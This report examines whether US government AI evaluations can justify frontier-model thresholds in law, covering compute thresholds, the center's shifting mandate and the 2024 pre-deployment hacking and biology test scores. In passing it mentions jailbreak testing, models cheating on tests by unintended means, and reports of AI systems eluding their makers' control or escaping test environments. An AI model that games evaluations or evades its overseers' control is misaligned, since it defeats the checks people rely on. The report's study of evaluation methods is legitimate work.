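# CAISI and NIST model evaluations as evidence for frontier AI thresholds

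## What CAISI is and what a frontier-model threshold does

A law on advanced AI has to say which models it covers, and lawmakers usually do this by setting a threshold. Only developers whose models are above it must publish safety plans, report incidents or allow tests. Someone then has to show that the threshold is in the right place. If it is too low, the law burdens people who build harmless models, and if it is too high or measures the wrong thing, the law leaves dangerous models uncovered.

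The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the U.S. Commerce Department, is one public source of evidence for frontier AI thresholds. It tests advanced models and publishes some of the results. It did not design those tests to determine where to set a legal threshold, so how far lawmakers can rely on them is an open question.

### The center and its powers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and the head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director.

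The US government announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it inside NIST, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. An executive order of September 29, 2026 then told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though existing statutes keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). By October 12, Reuters was calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "CAISI" here means the center under all three names.

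NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current tasks. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors. It also helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, works with the defense and intelligence agencies on test methods, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

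Nothing on that list lets CAISI license a model, forbid its release or compel a developer to hand it over. The Associated Press story contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI can do the equivalent of the crash test if the developer provides the model. In mid-2026 it also had no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the center into law, which had cleared only a House committee at that point.

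The government can restrict a model by other means. On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received an export control directive to halt foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the government gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Officials could do this without publishing any evidence. A legislature writing a general rule for all developers has a harder job, because it has to justify its threshold with reasons that hold for models nobody has built yet.

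### Lines drawn by compute and lines drawn by capability

Most such rules have so far used a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set its reporting threshold for general models at 10^26 operations, and state legislators later used the same figure.

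A developer can work out the number from the design of the model. For the usual kind of language model the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^26 and is over it.

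The hardware gives a second estimate of training compute. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. The chips then perform a total of 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations after about 145 days.

The main attraction for legislators is that developers can do both calculations before training begins. Legislators worry about capability, meaning what the model could help someone do, but nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, and a duty that begins only after release may come too late to prevent harm. Compute is also a single number, and it tracks cost closely enough that a threshold of 10^26 excludes universities and small firms without the law having to name them. It has been a fair guide to capability too, since models trained in similar ways generally get better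 with more compute.

Training compute remains a stand-in for ability, and it doesn't always track what a model can do. Researchers find training methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. A model may also do better when it has more computing time to work on a problem after training, which the training count leaves out. Suppose a given ability needs a third as much compute each year. If a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year, an equally capable one would take under 7 × 10^25 next year and fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law can also cover a model that is no use for anything dangerous, if training it took enough compute.

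A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests rather than on a stand-in for capability. The chief federal example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system's cyber capability makes it a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers to let it examine new systems during a 30-day window before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the scheme does not require a license. The order did not define a covered frontier model but gave agencies until August 1 to do so.

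A threshold of this kind does not become outdated when training gets cheaper, but it is hard to apply in practice. Someone has to test the model, which requires a finished or nearly finished model, access to it, and a test that measures the right thing. A developer planning a training run cannot be certain whether the resulting model will cross the threshold. The threshold also changes developers' incentives. Developers like high scores when they advertise a model, but a developer who would face new duties above a certain score has a reason to prefer a low one.

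Capability tests also matter to a legislator who uses a compute threshold, because they can show whether the threshold is well placed. For example, a tester might find that four of five models above 10^26 can carry out a dangerous task, but so can three of five models below it. The threshold would then include one model unnecessarily and miss three that it should cover. Lowering it enough to cover those three would also bring in any weak models in between. This check requires a capability score and a compute figure for the same models, and developers often don't disclose the compute figure.

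### What happens in a capability evaluation

NIST uses "evaluation" to mean a way to assess and compare how AI models perform on different tasks. In a simple test of hacking skill, for example, testers might set up a computer with a security flaw and hide a secret string of characters on it. They tell the model to find the string and give it a command line, some ordinary hacking tools and a budget of, say, ten dollars' worth of computing. The model works alone until it finds the string or the money runs out. A script then checks the answer and records a one if it is correct and a zero if not. If the testers have 40 such tasks and let the model try each one five times, 90 successes in the 200 attempts give an average score of 45 percent.

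A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a held-out benchmark, the testers keep the tasks private, so developers cannot have trained the model on the answers, but outsiders also cannot inspect the tasks to judge their quality.

The 45 percent score is imprecise. If all 200 attempts were independent, the standard error (the usual measure of how far chance alone might move the score) would be about 3.5 percentage points. But the five attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together, so in the worst case the testers have only 40 independent results and a standard error of nearly 8 points. Regulators could not say with any confidence whether this model falls above or below a legal threshold of 50 percent. NIST AI 800-3, part of CAISI's guidance on method, addresses this sort of problem by arguing that evaluators should be explicit about the statistical model behind their analysis.

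The score also depends on the set-up. The same model might solve many more of the tasks with better tools, a more helpful prompt or a budget of a hundred dollars instead of ten. Making these choices to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. A high score shows that the model has the ability, unless it reached the answers in a way the testers did not intend, a form of cheating that CAISI has discussed on its research blog. A low score may only mean that the testers gave up early, so anyone who wants to use one to exempt a model from a law needs to know how hard the testers tried.

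Safeguards also make the results harder to interpret. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A tester who uses the public product therefore measures ability and safeguards together. If the developer supplies a version without safeguards, the tester can measure ability alone. Both results are useful, but the first can understate ability, because a model that refuses all hacking tasks may still be able to do them.

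The distinction is sharper for an open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines without the developer's filters, and a modest amount of further training can remove its tendency to refuse. The developer cannot recall the copies, so the model's ability without safeguards is the figure that matters most to a legislator. Testers also do not need permission to evaluate an open-weight model. CAISI has assessed such models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, but it depends on the developer for access to a closed American model before its release, in what is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

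### Five tests for the evidence

NIST's listed publications include assessments of Chinese models, guidance on how to run tests, and a joint pre-deployment evaluation with the British government's testing body, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These publications differ greatly as a basis for a law, and five questions help to sort them.

1. Is it public? Legislators cannot debate a result they have not seen, and companies cannot contest it. The answer may be "partly", as when testers publish a score and withhold the tasks. It may also change over time. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research. That was too sweeping, since NIST's list includes an item on a Z.ai model released in August 2026 and a draft guide that is open for comment until February 2027. But the voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which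 the White House finalized in August, was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

2. Can others repeat it? For this an outside group needs the model, the tasks and the elicitation settings. An assessment of an open-weight model on a public benchmark can meet all three conditions. A test of an unreleased model usually fails on the first, and once the developer has changed the model, even the original testers may be unable to run it again.

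3. Does it cover the models the law would cover? The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not extend to all frontier companies. Evidence about two firms, or about Chinese models alone, is a weak basis for a line that every large developer will have to observe. To place the line, a legislator also needs results for models just below it, and testers have less reason to spend time on those.

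4. Does it measure the risk the law is meant to reduce? CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A legislator whose concern is that AI systems may slip out of human control can learn something from a hacking score, though only indirectly. Even within one field the gap can be wide. A model may answer examination questions in virology well and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. What the novice gains is called uplift: the difference between how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it without. Measuring it takes an experiment with human participants.

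5. Who controls access and publication? A developer who grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time, or offer it on terms that limit what the testers see. On the government's side, a superior may hold a report back. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the center's findings could be altered or muted as a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the high-stakes outputs of AI should not be taken wholly on "institutional faith". The same can be asked of an official test score: how much of it does a reader have to take on trust?

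Few pieces of evidence will do well on all five tests, partly because meeting one can make it harder to meet another. Keeping test tasks secret protects a benchmark from contamination but makes the work harder for others to repeat. Testers who want to see a model before its release may have to accept the developer's terms, and the detailed results of a good test of weapons-related skills may be too dangerous to publish. Legislators have to decide which of these losses matters most for a given law. A partly secret score might be enough for a reporting duty that puts little burden on a developer, but a ban on release would need evidence that the developer could examine and challenge.

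## How the mandate changed from 2023 to 2026

CAISI has no statute of its own, so it takes its tasks from documents that a president or a Commerce Secretary can replace at any time. Between 2023 and 2026 these were an executive order, a statement by the Commerce Secretary, a White House plan and the mission text on NIST's website. Their wording affects which risks the center tests for and which models it examines, and so how much it can tell a legislator choosing a threshold.

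### The 2023 order and the institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order gave the main testing tasks to the Commerce Department and NIST, and the government created the US AI Safety Institute the next month to support that work, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024).

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), centers on what it calls a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

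- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities.

NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming (organized attempts to find a system's flaws) and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Commerce Secretary also had to require reports from companies developing dual-use models, under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters, and their results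 in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until NIST finished the guidance, they had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions that would bring a model under the reporting duty, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order made the Commerce Department responsible for both developing the tests and revising the threshold, though it did not require the Secretary to base the new conditions on NIST's tests. None of the later documents about the center gives one department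 both responsibilities.

The institute described its purpose in terms of safety. According to NIST, its May 2024 strategic vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science.

### The June 2025 statement

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty and for the department's duty to revise the threshold. A new order (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. The institute, which had worked under the rescinded order, continued to operate for some months afterward.

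The administration considered keeping "safety" in the agency's name. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the press release gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before. The final version, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was issued on June 3 and dropped "safety" from the name. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators and that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and took it to mean a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

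The list of duties below Lutnick's remarks is more precise. It keeps the voluntary agreements with developers, the unclassified testing for national security risks and the work on guidelines. It still names cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons or a model's evasion of human control. The words "such as" precede the three dangers, so the center may study others, but it has no instruction to do so.

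The statement also tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" but does not define the term. The phrase most naturally means dangers that testers can show in a test, rather than ones they expect from theory or trends.

Most of the other additions concern foreign countries. Order 14110 had dealt with foreign developers mainly by directing the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. Under the 2025 statement, CAISI must assess the foreign systems themselves, comparing their capabilities with those of American systems, tracking their adoption, and looking for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and "malign foreign influence". The center must also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American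 dominance of international AI standards. The 2023 order had called for working with other countries, including competitors, on common approaches to shared challenges.

### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. The plan, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives CAISI a longer and more varied list of jobs than the statement did.

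Some of CAISI's tasks extend the work on foreign models. It is to study whether advanced Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and publish the results "as appropriate". It is also to help the intelligence agencies and others gather and share intelligence on foreign AI projects that may affect national security.

Other tasks resemble what the old institute might have done. The plan calls for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and it returns radiological and nuclear dangers to the list. The Institute for Law & AI's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed this section for recognizing that the most powerful systems may soon pose new kinds of national security risk, and added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried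 it out.

The plan also restores part of what the June statement had left out. It proposes a program, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA with CAISI's help, on interpretability (working out why a model produced a given answer), systems for controlling AI, and resistance to attack. Its stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict. This research could eventually help people keep AI systems under control. But the program isn't meant to test whether particular models try to evade control, so it would not give legislators scores to compare with a threshold.

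One passage of the plan suggests that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. It also calls for NIST, including CAISI, to publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. An agency that regulates medical devices or banks, for example, could use such tests to check compliance with its existing rules. The passage does not call for anyone to decide which models a new law should cover.

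| Subject | Order 14110 and the institute, 2023–24 | Commerce statement, June 2025 | Action Plan tasks for CAISI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from developers | Required reports and voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Partnership with developers |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Yes | Not named | Yes |
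| Evasion of human control | Yes | Not named | Research on control |
| Testing of foreign models | Not a named task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, influence | Also censorship and party talking points |
| Foreign governments | Common approaches to shared challenges | Opposition to burdensome rules | No separate task |
| Revising a legal threshold | Duty of the Commerce Secretary | None | None |

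### The new words of September 2026

The order that renamed CAISI as CAISSI, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), changes the official term for artificial intelligence without creating a new category of system. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes its policy clause, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the term "Artificial Intelligence" where the new one applies. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines super intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Executive Order 14110 used the same definition in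 2023.

NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*, has a revision date of September 30, the day after the order. The center's mission text on the NIST site repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI" throughout and "NIST staff" replacing the name of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in two places. The 2026 renaming left all six duties in place, with the same three example risks and the same focus on "demonstrable risks".

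This could still change if the legal definition does. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. That period ended on November 28. A narrower definition, such as one limited to the most capable systems, would make the term useful for drawing a legal line. If NIST adopted it, CAISI's mission would cover fewer systems.

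For now, the new vocabulary mostly creates a risk of misreading. AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu of California has said Congress will reserve the term for models at or near that level. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". If Congress passed a law on "super intelligence" in Lieu's sense, a CAISI report on "SI systems" might not concern any of the models the law covered. Anyone drafting a threshold will need to define the covered models in the text rather than borrow the term from CAISI's reports.

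### Did the work change or only the purpose?

Observers disagreed in 2025 about how much the first renaming mattered. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie. He pointed to the continuing focus on model evaluation, security vulnerabilities and risks from domestic and foreign models. His group wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, so it had a reason to stress what both parties could support.

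Carvao (2025) took the opposite view in a second article that July, describing the renaming as a pivot from a vision of AI governance built on long-term risk reduction and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a position between the two, saying the center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

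The center's duties support Carson on the testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Carvao on most of the surrounding work. The center's later publications provide a further check. NIST lists 21 news items and publications from late 2024 to November 2026, and 19 of them can be dated to before or after June 2025. The other two are an undated article on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and a page about the 2025 reorganization.

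| Main subject | Before June 2025 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of measuring and evaluating AI | 0 | 5 |
| Assessments of Chinese models | 0 | 4 |
| Guidelines and standards on misuse, incidents or agents | 1 | 2 |
| Agreements with other organizations | 0 | 2 |
| Joint work with UK AISI | 1 | 1 |
| Collaboration with American developers | 0 | 1 |
| International meetings | 1 | 0 |
| Subject unclear from the summary | 0 | 1 |
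| Total | 3 | 16 |

CAISI has clearly turned toward evaluating Chinese models. All four assessments it lists as its own work since June 2025 are of Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai. The one earlier evaluation on the list is a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute.

However, the change of mandate is only one possible cause. DeepSeek became widely known outside China only in January 2025, so an office with the old mandate would probably have tested its models too. An American developer that shares an unreleased model may also want the results kept private, while CAISI faces no such limit with an open-weight Chinese model. The list therefore shows what CAISI publishes, which may differ a good deal from what its staff work on. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed,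 according to ABC News.

The five items on methods, the largest group, fit either reading. They include guidance on the statistics of evaluation, a review of how organizations monitor AI systems after release, and a November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The old institute could have published all three. The 2023 order also covered uplift, in its language about lowering the barrier for non-experts to make weapons.

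The count can't show whether CAISI gave up work on loss of control. None of the three earlier items is mainly about that topic, so the list includes no such work that the center could have dropped. One of the newest items comes close to the topic, since it gives advice on preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and test their models. Three items are also too few to represent the institute's early work, and the list leaves out its first year.

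The documents and the list favor Carson's reading on basic testing methods and Carvao's on the choice of published subjects. For thresholds, the clearest change came in January 2025, before either renaming, when the Commerce Department lost its duty to keep the compute threshold up to date. Order 14409 has since created a federal capability threshold, but through a separate, classified process.

### What the shift means for a legal threshold

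If a new law made each of the three dangers in the 2023 order a reason to cover a model, the legislature could not count on CAISI for test results on one of them, evasion of human control. It would have to get those results from developers, independent testers or a foreign body such as UK AISI, or ask Congress to give CAISI the task. CAISI has clear instructions to study cyberattacks. It also has instructions to study weapons, although the nuclear and radiological part depends on the Action Plan and on agencies with the right expertise.

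CAISI would not need new instructions to study loss of control over AI systems. By September 2026, there were alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, according to ABC News. A model that breaks out of a test environment demonstrates a risk about as clearly as a test can, so the word "demonstrable" in the mandate need not exclude this work. The center's leaders would still have to choose it over tasks that the mission text names.

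The focus on demonstrable risks causes a different problem with timing. Demonstrability is a sensible standard for evidence, because companies and courts can examine a result that testers have obtained. But a threshold has to work for future models, and legislators who wait for testers to demonstrate a danger will set the threshold after at least one model has crossed it. The 2023 definition allowed for this to some extent by including models that someone could "easily" modify to become dangerous. CAISI could do something similar by publishing results for successive models, so that legislators could see a capability approaching a dangerous level before any model reached it.

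Some laws aim at other harms, such as discrimination, and CAISI's mission gives them little support. The 2023 order had a good deal to say about discrimination, workers and consumers, but its specific instructions to NIST on evaluation already concentrated on cybersecurity and biosecurity, so the old institute may not have been much more use here. The Action Plan moves NIST further away from these subjects. It tells the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. (The framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out.)

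The extra attention to Chinese models helps in checking compute thresholds. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and, if the amount of training data is known, make a rough estimate of the compute used to train it. Combined with a CAISI capability score for the same model, that estimate gives legislators one data point for checking a threshold. Chinese models that are somewhat behind the American leaders may also fall close to the threshold, where evidence is scarce. But the scores provide little evidence about the closed American models on which most of the burden of an American law would fall.

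The other work on foreign systems has less bearing on thresholds. Backdoors and a tendency to repeat party slogans are defects in particular models, and a small model can have them as easily as a large one. Such findings could justify keeping a named product out of government offices, but not setting a general threshold at one level of compute or capability rather than another. Adoption figures show how many people a flawed model might reach, which could support a threshold based on the number of users.

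CAISI's duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation may affect who can use its evidence. A European regulator who cited CAISI's test results to justify a strict threshold would be relying on an office whose mission includes arguing against such rules. The duty does not cover US federal or state laws, and nothing in the documents requires CAISI to change or withhold a result because of it.

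## Tests of US models under voluntary agreements

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. An American law would apply mainly to these companies, so the tests ought to be CAISI's best evidence for a legal threshold. CAISI has done a good deal of this testing but published little of it, and its most detailed reports cover two models from late 2024.

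### The agreements

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced its first agreements, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda set out a framework for access to "major new models" before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

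NIST (2026) gave more detail in March 2026, in slides for an outside advisory committee. CAISI's memoranda give it "privileged access" to models before and after release. Developers waive their terms of service, so testers may jailbreak a model (trick it into answering requests it should refuse) and probe it for security flaws. CAISI and the developers share evaluation results in confidence to improve safeguards and test methods.

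On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of AI models, including clearance before release. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not say which clauses had changed. A spokesperson told Axios only that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

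| Subject | August 2024 announcement | Descriptions from March and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release |
| Versions with weaker safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply them |
| Attacks on safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers waive their terms of service |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
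| Evaluators from other agencies | Not mentioned | May take part |
| Test results | Feedback to developers, with UK AISI | Confidential sharing |
| Right to publish | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The 2024 memoranda may already have contained some of these terms, since the announcement was short. For example, Anthropic was supplying versions of its models without safeguards by September 2025.

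*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), a newsletter article, reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to provide models with few or no guardrails. NIST says only that developers "frequently" do this, which does not commit any of them to do it for the next model. This matters to anyone relying on the results, because testing a model only with its guardrails in place could understate its ability.

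According to the same article, the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements. NIST's announcements give no minimum period of access and do not define a "major" model. They also do not specify whether CAISI can publish a finding over a developer's objection, or what happens if testers find something alarming shortly before a planned release.

Meta is not among the five. NIST's list of CAISI's updates, which runs to November 2026, shows no later agreement with a developer, but it also omits the May announcement, so it isn't a reliable record of who has signed. One of the May companies may have signed earlier, because the March slides mention "3 MOUs with Frontier labs" at a time when the government had named only two labs. But the same line names UK AISI and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, so it isn't clear what the number three covers.

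### The TRAINS taskforce

Testing a model for weapons-related skills requires weapons experts, many of whom work in other agencies. CAISI brings them in through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The government set up the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were participating.

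The group's members lend expertise, equipment and staff. They develop new tests together, assess national security risks and red-team models. When the group was founded, its subjects included radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, a wider range than the three dangers named in CAISI's mission text. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) expected its researchers to help evaluate models before release and work out which safeguards new models might need.

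The test of OpenAI's o1 model is a rare public example of other agencies taking part. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on how the model's strengths might carry over to real attacks. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institute published the hacking scores but not the specialists' conclusions, which a legislator might have found more useful.

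According to NIST's March slides, one goal of the TRAINS taskforce is to distribute findings to national security agencies for their own use. The slides list no similar goal for the public or Congress. The taskforce had not disclosed its benchmarks by May 2026.

### The two joint reports of 2024

The institute and UK AISI jointly tested two American models in late 2024 and published a long technical report on each. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, and the report followed on November 19. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the report followed on December 18. Each company saw the initial findings before releasing its model.

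The first report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. (US AISI was CAISI's original name.) The second, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers the same areas except safeguards. Before the full tests, staff ran practice tasks, read the logs for faults, and adjusted the prompts and tools.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. At each step, the testers' software sent it the task and a record of its work so far, then ran its proposed command in an isolated environment.

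| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| 9 machine learning projects (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
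| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In November, the testers used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o as comparison models, though not every test included all three. They added the upgraded Sonnet for the December report.

A hacking challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. That suits hacking, because an attacker who sees at once that an attack has failed will try again. The US challenges came from Cybench, a public benchmark drawn from hacking competitions, and each attempt ended after 100 messages. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Its experts graded each challenge by the skill level it required, where "apprentice" means someone with one to three years of professional experience.

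US AISI scored the machine learning tests differently. It gave the model nine projects, such as training a program to recognize marine animals in photographs. A score of zero meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100 percent meant matching the best human entry where a public ranking existed.

Most of the gaps in the table are too small to be strong evidence of a difference between the models. UK AISI used 14 apprentice-level challenges in November, so Sonnet's 36 percent comes to five solved and the comparison model's 29 percent to four. Sonnet led by one challenge, and its score had a standard error of about 13 points. The difference in the machine learning projects was not statistically significant either.

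The clearest advance was on Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges. These included every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. The standard error of 8 percentage points mainly reflects how the score might change with a different set of challenges, so it doesn't cast doubt on o1's lead on these 40.

UK AISI also had people help the upgraded Sonnet with tasks it had failed alone, to find out how much help it needed. In one case they gave it the correct method of attack and some of the code, and it still could not write a working exploit. These tests came closer to measuring uplift than the automated scores did, but they covered only three tasks.

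#### Biology

US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory research, with 1,166 questions in total. PhD-level experts had answered the same kinds of question, providing a human baseline. The upgraded Sonnet did clearly worse than the experts on planning cloning experiments, laboratory protocols and reading figures. It was about level with them on reading tables and slightly ahead on DNA and protein sequences.

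The model outperformed the experts on sequence tasks only when US AISI gave it a programming environment with standard, free biology software. Without those tools, it performed worse than the experts. A regulator with a threshold at "expert level" would have reached opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on whether the testers had installed the software.

For o1, the testers also changed 200 of the sequence questions from multiple choice to open questions. Scores generally fell, so some of the earlier success probably came from ruling out wrong options. But the testers also marked o1 wrong for near misses, such as answering 380 when the answer key had 379.

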